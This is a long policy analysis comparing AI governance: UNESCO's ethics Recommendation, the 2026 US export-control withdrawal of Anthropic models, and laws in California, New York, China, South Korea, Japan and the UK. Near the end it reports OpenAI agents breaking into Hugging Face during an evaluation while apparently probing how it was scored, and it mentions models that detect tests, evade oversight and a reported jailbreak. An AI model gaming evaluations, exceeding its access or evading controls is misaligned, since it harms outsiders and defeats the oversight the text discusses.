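Many more countries have started the readiness assessment than have finished it. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* gives a figure of 50 countries for 2023. By November 2025 UNESCO counted over 70 in which the assessment was "being implemented", which is not a count of completed assessments. Laos was preparing to launch its report in January 2026 (UNESCO, 2026), and Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches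 UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The Ethical Impact Assessment is less advanced. A project with European Commission funding is piloting both tools in 18 countries.

### Chile, from assessment to policy

Chile was the first country to complete the readiness assessment, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. It had published a national AI policy in 2021 and wanted to update it. UNESCO spent about a year on the assessment with the Chilean government and a consultancy, Foresight Consulting. The firm describes three stages: a diagnosis of the national situation, a roadmap drawn up with interested groups, and policy recommendations (Foresight Consulting, 2024). More than 300 people gave their opinions, according to Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotional agency.

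The assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and sharing, and that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment. According to indicelatam.cl, the website of an index of AI in Latin America, it mainly recommended that Chile prioritise data protection and cybersecurity laws, study AI's effects on culture and the environment, retrain workers, and create a specialised body to oversee its AI policy.

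On 7 May 2024 Chile's government presented an updated policy and a bill to regulate AI. According to UNESCO, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the update incorporated the results of the assessment. Her statement is the best evidence that the assessment influenced Chile's policy, because she was in charge and the policy did change. But she and UNESCO both had an interest in presenting the project as a success. Marca Chile cites the arrival of generative AI as another reason the new version goes further into governance and ethics.

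The evidence that UNESCO shaped the bill is much weaker. The bill sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to no evident risk, and UNESCO describes its ethical principles as aligned with the Recommendation. But the Recommendation has no such levels, while the EU's 2021 draft had very similar ones. An earlier Chilean bill, from April 2023, also classified AI systems by risk, according to the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026). UNESCO may have influenced the details, but it probably did not supply the basic design. The assessment has also not yet led to a binding AI law. The law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Chile* describes the draft legislation as still under discussion in Congress, and reports that Chile refers to the Recommendation mainly in policy and proposed laws.

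### How much has the Recommendation changed?

A law may cite the Recommendation without having been influenced by it. To show an effect, a researcher would need to find a rule the country previously lacked, trace it to UNESCO's advice, and exclude other sources such as the AI Act. Chile's updated policy partly meets this test, but its bill does not.

UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states bring the Recommendation's principles into national laws and policies, but this figure does not show how many laws changed. In El Salvador, the assessment praised a legal framework that already existed, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, so the assessment cannot have produced that framework. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), says that UNDP completed 26 AI assessments of its own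 between 2024 and 2026, which makes it harder to tell whose advice a government followed. The report starts from the fact that countries are already adopting AI, so some governments are assessing their readiness after adoption has begun, which is rather late for precaution.

The Recommendation seems to have had little effect on what companies do. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice* gathered information on 3,000 companies, of which 44% reported having an AI strategy but only one in ten had publicly committed to any AI governance framework. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* adds that companies are sidelining human rights and environmental effects when they manage AI risks. Without comparable figures from before 2021, nobody can tell whether the Recommendation has improved matters slightly or not at all.

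A fair criticism of the Recommendation is that nobody enforces it. When the states adopted it, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, said that the agency would ask them to report regularly on their progress (Beijing Normal University, *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*). States may not respond, however. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on open science at the same conference, and only 77 countries contributed to the first joint report on it (Japan's Current Awareness Portal, *ユネスコ、「オープンサイエンスに関する勧告」を受けた、加盟国の取組状況をまとめた初の統合報告書を公開*). *Review of management and administration*, a UN inspection report (Goitsemang, 2026), also found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking its decisions and that this weakens accountability.

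The Recommendation's broad wording is a more serious weakness than its lack of penalties. A government can comply with a voluntary rule if it knows what the rule requires, but a phrase such as "mass surveillance" lets each state decide that its own programme does not count. Vague terms probably made it easier for 193 states to agree, but they make it hard to show that any state has failed to comply.

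Defenders can fairly reply that the Recommendation put some ideas into an agreed international text before binding laws did. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) welcomed its language on mass surveillance, on conserving resources and on the rights of people affected by AI, which it called "sorely missing" from the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. Defenders can also point out that campaigners and officials in different countries can cite the same text, which their own governments have accepted.

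The other reply is that UNESCO's advice reaches governments that might otherwise have no organised review at all. Cambodia, for example, had no finalised AI strategy and somewhat fragmented institutions at the time of its 2025 assessment, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). The assessment can also involve many people. India's drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. This is a reasonable case for using the Recommendation to prepare governments to regulate. It does little to show that the text protects against a dangerous system, because no developer has to do anything until a government passes a law.

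### The United States leaves

In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, as UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported. It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. South Asian Herald's *United States to Withdraw from UNESCO by End of 2026* quotes US complaints about "divisive social and cultural causes" and the UN's development goals, and the US objection to the admission of Palestine as a member state; AI was not among the reasons given.

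Withdrawal by the United States has almost no legal effect on the Recommendation, which is not binding. The country was not a member when other states adopted the Recommendation, because President Trump had ordered an earlier withdrawal in 2017. It rejoined under President Biden in 2023.

The financial effect of the US withdrawal also looks modest. The American share of UNESCO's budget is about 8%, and the agency expected only a limited impact, according to an AFP report in Aletihad. Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* puts the expected US contribution for 2025 at $75 million. The US government is not among the main funders UNESCO names for its AI assessments, which are the Japanese government, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American charity. A smaller general budget could still leave fewer staff to run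 the projects.

The political loss is larger. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* warns that the United States will give up its part in future discussions of education, culture and science. From January, UNESCO will also have no American government among its members to hold to paragraph 120 of the Recommendation. Under that paragraph, developers from countries with ethical standards on AI should respect those standards when they export to countries that have none. Many of the most capable models that Chile, Kenya or Laos might import come from American companies.

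## How much precaution do other countries' AI laws contain?

The US Congress has never passed a general AI law, yet in June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw two of its most capable models within hours. How cautious a country is therefore depends on what its officials do as well as on its statutes. Useful points of comparison between countries are what triggers a duty, whether the duty applies before release, who must prove what, and whether the state can stop a system.

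### The American executive order and the June withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs officials to test AI models' hacking abilities in secret. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

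The order applies to models based on their measured abilities, which are a more direct sign of danger than the computing power the EU counts. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The government also sets the threshold through a classified process, so a developer has to ask it whether a model has crossed the threshold.

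Ten days later, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, which had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

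The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

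If Anthropic was right, the demonstration was poor evidence for singling out its model, because a test result that acceptable models would also produce has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. If Sacks was right, the ratio was high and the government had a good reason to act quickly. Three days after the letter, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the facts were still unclear.

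The legal basis is also uncertain because the government did not publish one. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

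The difficulty is that export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and customers use Fable over the internet while its weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was inadequate. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that under the current rules "theoretical or potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. It also gives the government's best reply, which is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities, so access may amount to handing over part of the technology.

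Commerce first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

The American action meets the European Commission's five requirements for a precautionary measure unevenly. It does well on review, since officials lifted the controls in less than three weeks, but badly on non-discrimination, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. There is also little sign that officials weighed the drawbacks of cutting off a product with hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible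 for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. His best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched the model to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

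No published rule in the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A developer that declined to show its model to the government would break no known law, and the executive order expressly rules out a permit. Conner replies that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best products will treat a request as an order. This is persuasive as a description of the summer of 2026, but the evidence for a lasting system comes from two companies over a few weeks, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay even without the threat.

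Applicants for an ordinary licence also know what they have to show, and can usually appeal. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to obtain it. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. It did so despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

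The secrecy leaves some basic questions open. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to the United Kingdom because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

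Not all critics of the June action want a more permissive policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and objects that it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law, and several bills in Congress would create one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the more traditional complaint that limiting releases will slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

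Secrecy also weakens the argument that the policy improves safety. Strong precaution works by giving developers a reason to produce evidence, since they can proceed once they have enough. A developer that does not know the standard cannot design its tests to meet it, and may do better to spend money on good relations with officials than on testing.

### California, New York and Colorado

The published American rules for frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

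The California Legislature's text requires these large developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. By the day it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

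Under California's SB 53, the developer chooses its own thresholds, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice, but breaking its own framework is an offence. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. SB 53 gives California no power to delay or stop a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

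California's law is clearer than the EU's about models that are not yet on sale. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and to send the state a summary, normally every three months.

Its duty to report incidents is much narrower than that in the EU's Code, under which a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report. Suppose a model breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially increased the catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

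New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it closely follows California's law, with identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

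Large developers must file a statement with New York's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts but contains no evidence of safety, so the requirement falls short of a licence. The regulator may ask for more in future, because it can write new rules as needed. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's agency lacks this broad power.

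Colorado chose an approach closer to the EU's high-risk rules. It focuses on risky uses of AI, while California focuses on the developers of large models (Latham & Watkins, 2025). Colorado's 2024 law aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help to make important decisions, such as whom to hire. In its original form, it required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination, and required most users to carry out impact assessments. As of early 2026, the law was due to take effect on 30 June that year, after state legislators postponed it from February (Alston & Bird, 2026). Since the start has already moved once and the federal government opposes such laws, a company that sells hiring software in Colorado should check which rules now apply before relying on the 2024 text.

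### China's checks on public chatbots

China has no single AI law either, but it requires more of chatbot providers before launch than the EU does. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a condition regulators interpret broadly, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

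In practice, the filing is a review before launch. The provider submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, officials examine it and may test the model, and the provider waits for them to accept the filing before launching. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A company that builds its product on a model already on the list goes through a simpler registration.

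A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. Regulators rarely set numerical limits on both missed harms and false alarms, as this document does, though its limits apply to single answers and not to whole systems.

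Most of the 31 risks on the committee's list concern a model's output. The list includes content that endangers the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. China thus applies something close to strong precaution, but partly to protect the government from criticism. Testing for these risks gives little evidence of whether a model could escape its developer's control. The Interim Measures also exempt research and internal use, so they don't cover an escape before launch.

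After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from producing it, retrain the model if necessary, and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations and have foreign services blocked. The Lyon company's CV tool would probably fall outside these rules because it serves employers rather than the public. But an employer using it in China would first need to assess its effects, because the Personal Information Protection Law requires this for automated decisions about people.

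Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required two labels on AI-generated content, one that users can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users when they find it or suspect that content is AI-generated. The EU's marking duties, which began almost a year later, do not require platforms to search for unlabelled content in this way.

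China may adopt a broader AI law. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover development and internal testing, which the rules on public services leave out. But the government had earlier put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025.

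China is also preparing export controls. In October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American letter to Anthropic was much broader, since it covered anyone abroad who used Fable. Until a final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

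The ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which makes sense, but it also offers simplified licensing for future open-source exports, which are the hardest to reverse. That lighter treatment is hard to explain on safety grounds and probably reflects China's interest in having the rest of the world use its models.

### South Korea's law and its grace period

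South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it sets duties for particular uses of AI and for very large models. The uses it covers, which it calls "high-impact", include healthcare, energy, transport, loans and hiring.

The Lyon company would therefore have to plan how to manage its CV tool's risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, provide for human oversight and keep records. It would have to work out in advance whether the tool was high-impact, and could ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm this. It would also have to tell users beforehand that the product used AI. But it would not need a conformity assessment, and under the Act, companies need only make an effort to assess a high-impact system's effects on fundamental rights.

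The threshold for large models is 10²⁶ operations, as in California, and a government decree adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents. They must report the results to the ministry but do not have to wait for its approval.

The penalties are small. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and applies only to a few specific failures, such as not telling users about the AI or ignoring an order. So a company that manages its risks badly is not fined unless it also ignores an order from the ministry.

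The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it would not impose fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. Unlike the EU's delay, the grace period leaves companies' duties in force, and officials can advise them on how to comply. This lets the regulator learn which requirements work before it fines anyone, but companies that comply during the grace period bear costs that less careful competitors can avoid.

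### Japan and the United Kingdom rely on existing law

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mainly encourages AI research and use. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan for AI. Companies are to cooperate with government policy. If AI infringes people's rights, the government can study the case and give companies guidance or advice, but the Act does not impose fines, require tests before release or let the government withdraw a product.

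Japan's laws on privacy, copyright, medical devices and crime still apply to AI. The government's reasoning resembles the mild innovation principle, because it wanted to respond to risks without discouraging companies in a country that uses AI less than its competitors do. The power to investigate has some precautionary value because it helps officials learn about risks before they decide whether to regulate. But a company can ignore their advice without breaking any rule in the Act.

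The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its policy paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles, such as safety and fairness, to apply in their own fields. The precautions required therefore depend on what a system is used for. AI that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, in which case it has to meet safety requirements before sale. Under data protection law, an employer would probably have to assess the CV tool's effects on applicants' privacy and other rights before using it, and the Information Commissioner could order the employer to stop using applicants' data unlawfully.

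No sector regulator is responsible for the general dangers of a frontier model. The AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests such models before release, but only if developers agree. Anthropic reports that the institute, the US government and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. This is more scrutiny than many compulsory schemes provide. But a voluntary arrangement is weakest where precaution matters most, because a developer that expects bad results can refuse the test or release the model anyway.

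Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but had published no bill by the end of 2025. In October 2025, ministers instead proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could try out products under supervision while regulators relaxed some existing rules. Such trials can produce useful evidence about a product in a hospital or a law firm, but they do not require frontier developers to have their models tested.

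### Is Europe cautious and America permissive?

The common view that Europe is cautious about new technology and America is permissive was already doubtful before AI. *The Reality of Precaution* (Wiener, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) compared European and American regulation of many risks since 1970 and found that neither side was consistently more precautionary. For example, Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States was stricter about the risk of catching mad cow disease through donated blood.

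The contrast between the EU and the United States is largely accurate for AI that makes decisions about people. The EU has a detailed law covering hiring software, and the United States has no federal equivalent. But until the EU law's duties take effect, rejected applicants in Paris and Chicago both rely mostly on older laws against discrimination, though the applicant in Paris also has stronger data protection rights.

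For frontier models, the EU is not clearly more precautionary than the US. The US government forced a commercial model off the market in June over a reported jailbreak. The EU's AI Office gained the power to do so only in August, and in early December it was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about their models' break-ins. The EU also does not require permission before a release, whereas OpenAI in practice waited for the US government's permission.

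The EU still takes precautions more reliably than the United States, although the United States has shown that it can act faster. A European developer has to assess its model every time, whether or not anyone in government is worried. The American action in June singled out one company, apparently without a proper risk assessment, and it depended on the judgement of a few officials, who could just as easily have ignored the jailbreak.

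China requires the most before a public launch while also supporting its AI industry heavily. South Korea's duties are much like Europe's, but the fines for breaching them are very small. A single scale from cautious to permissive would hide these differences, so the table treats the four questions separately.

| | What triggers a duty? | Does it apply before release? | Who must prove what? | Can the state stop a system? |
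|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | No published standard | Yes in practice, through export controls of uncertain reach |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Report due by release day | Developer publishes its own risk assessment; the state must prove a violation | Not under SB 53 |
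| China | Public generative service that could influence opinion | Yes | Provider must show that it passes a security assessment | Yes |
| South Korea | High-impact use, generative AI or a very large model | Partly; no approval needed | Company documents how it manages risks; the ministry must find a violation | Yes, by ordering a company to stop a violation |
| Japan | No binding safety trigger in the AI Promotion Act | No | Government investigates and advises | Only under other laws |
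| United Kingdom | Existing laws for each sector, and data protection | Depends on the use; voluntary for frontier models | Depends on the sector | Only within a regulator's own field |

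## Should the most capable AI be held back until it is shown to be safe?

Strong precaution would keep the most capable models off the market, or even stop companies from building them, until the developer had shown that they were acceptably safe. Neither the EU nor the United States legally requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability. China requires a review before launch, but it mainly covers what a chatbot writes.

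### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in" for the project. The institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives reasons ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction.

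More than 50,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A reader commenting in a forum thread of the same name, started by plex (2025), cited a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the poll is weak evidence of how long a delay they would accept.

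An open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. One signatory of the 2025 statement, writing in Asia Times, stresses that it calls for a global ban, not another temporary pause. A six-month pause ends unless someone makes the case for extending it, whereas a ban puts the burden of proof on the people who want superintelligence, who must make the case for lifting it.

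Consensus is a lower standard than the certainty that Blackwelder's version of the precautionary principle demanded, but it is still vague, because the statement doesn't specify how many dissenting scientists would be enough to keep the ban in place. No one can test a superintelligence before it exists, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems that may behave differently. Supporters can reply that people shouldn't build superintelligence if they can't produce good evidence that it is safe. That position is consistent, but it could make the ban permanent even if superintelligence would be safe.

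A regulator would also have to stop work that falls short of superintelligence, such as very large training runs, because developers cannot be sure in advance what a run will produce. The public buy-in condition concerns consent more than safety, since people might reasonably refuse a perfectly controllable machine that took most of their jobs.

### The case for holding back

Some failures of a frontier model would be permanent. Nobody can recall published weights, and a model that copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control might be just as hard to remove. The value of keeping options open favours delay in such cases, and maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can make sense if little is lost by waiting.

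Capabilities are also growing quickly compared with the time lawmakers need. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it succeeds at half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

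A long time horizon shows that a model is capable, but not that it is dangerous. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks of that length would also complete ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again. METR's figures do support a narrower concern, that a regulator's evidence about frontier models goes out of date within months.

Proving a model safe is harder than measuring what it can do. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but when it reveals none, the testers may only have failed to bring the ability out. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release. Ordinary measurement error makes some harmless models look dangerous and some dangerous ones look harmless, but when a model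 behaves well only because it recognises a test, the error nearly always favours release.

The developers who hold most of the evidence also profit from releasing their models. In September 2026, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) joined many others in a letter to Senate leaders arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". A month later, critics saw an example in a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

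Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is close to the opposite of strong precaution, because the government could not block a model when the evidence of risk was incomplete. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

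*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but that the company said after the criticism that it would revise the draft. Anthropic had a respectable reason to want limits on the government's power, because in June officials had forced it to withdraw two models without publishing any standard. But a law can prevent arbitrary orders through published criteria and a right of appeal, without making officials wait until the danger is imminent.

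### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, aims to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

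The Collingridge dilemma includes the worry that a technology will become hard to change, but the rules for AI may become hard to change too. For instance, an agency that has hired people to check how much computation is used to train AI models has a reason to keep checking long after the amount has stopped being a useful sign of danger.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. The usual reply is that AI companies hold much of the evidence, and outsiders cannot get it unless a rule requires disclosure. If disclosure is the only source of that evidence, legislators who insist on seeing it before they require disclosure will wait indefinitely. *The 2026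 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, therefore recommends that policymakers set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

The reply is convincing as an argument for reporting and testing duties, which impose little burden and yield information whether or not the models prove dangerous. It is much less convincing as an argument for banning the building of a model, because a ban imposes a far greater burden and prevents anyone from studying that model.

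The two camps largely agree on reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, makes reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy. In their later essay, they point out that both sides support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and that they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. The main disagreement is over what should happen once the reports come in. Legislators could settle part of it in advance by specifying which test results would trigger which restrictions, since otherwise either side can always ask for more evidence.

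### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to harm than withhold powerful models. They favor finding and fixing security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, as well as in technology companies, to protect against hackers. They also favor screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match are a precedent, because they were freely available and became core tools for defenders.

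Withholding models, by contrast, relies on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps research.

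They do accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Suppose attackers will get some new hacking ability from an open model in six months, even if the first model with that ability is held back. If defenders can protect 10% of vulnerable systems each month, holding back the first model lets them protect 60% before the attacks begin. At 1% a month, they could protect only 6%. A delay therefore helps far more when a government invests in resilience, which gives governments that want resilience a reason to want the delay too.

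Resilience also works better against misuse than against loss of control. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restrictions is that they burden companies for harm that other people do with their tools. That objection doesn't fit the July 2026 break-in at the platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents took part, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The break-in is strong evidence that isolation can fail and that a developer's systems can harm outsiders while still in testing. It is much weaker evidence that such systems could cause a catastrophe, which would take far more than breaking into one company.

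Another difficulty is that *AI as Normal Technology* describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, without probabilities, while precaution also depends on the bad outcomes. If they are right about the median but there is still a 5% chance of something far worse, the threshold for restricting a model could be very low. They answer that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This argument about the harm of a false alarm is strongest against a general ban and weakest against a few months of testing. A review in Jotwell points out that their case also leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

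### The cryptography dispute

Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a historical example. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the controls, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

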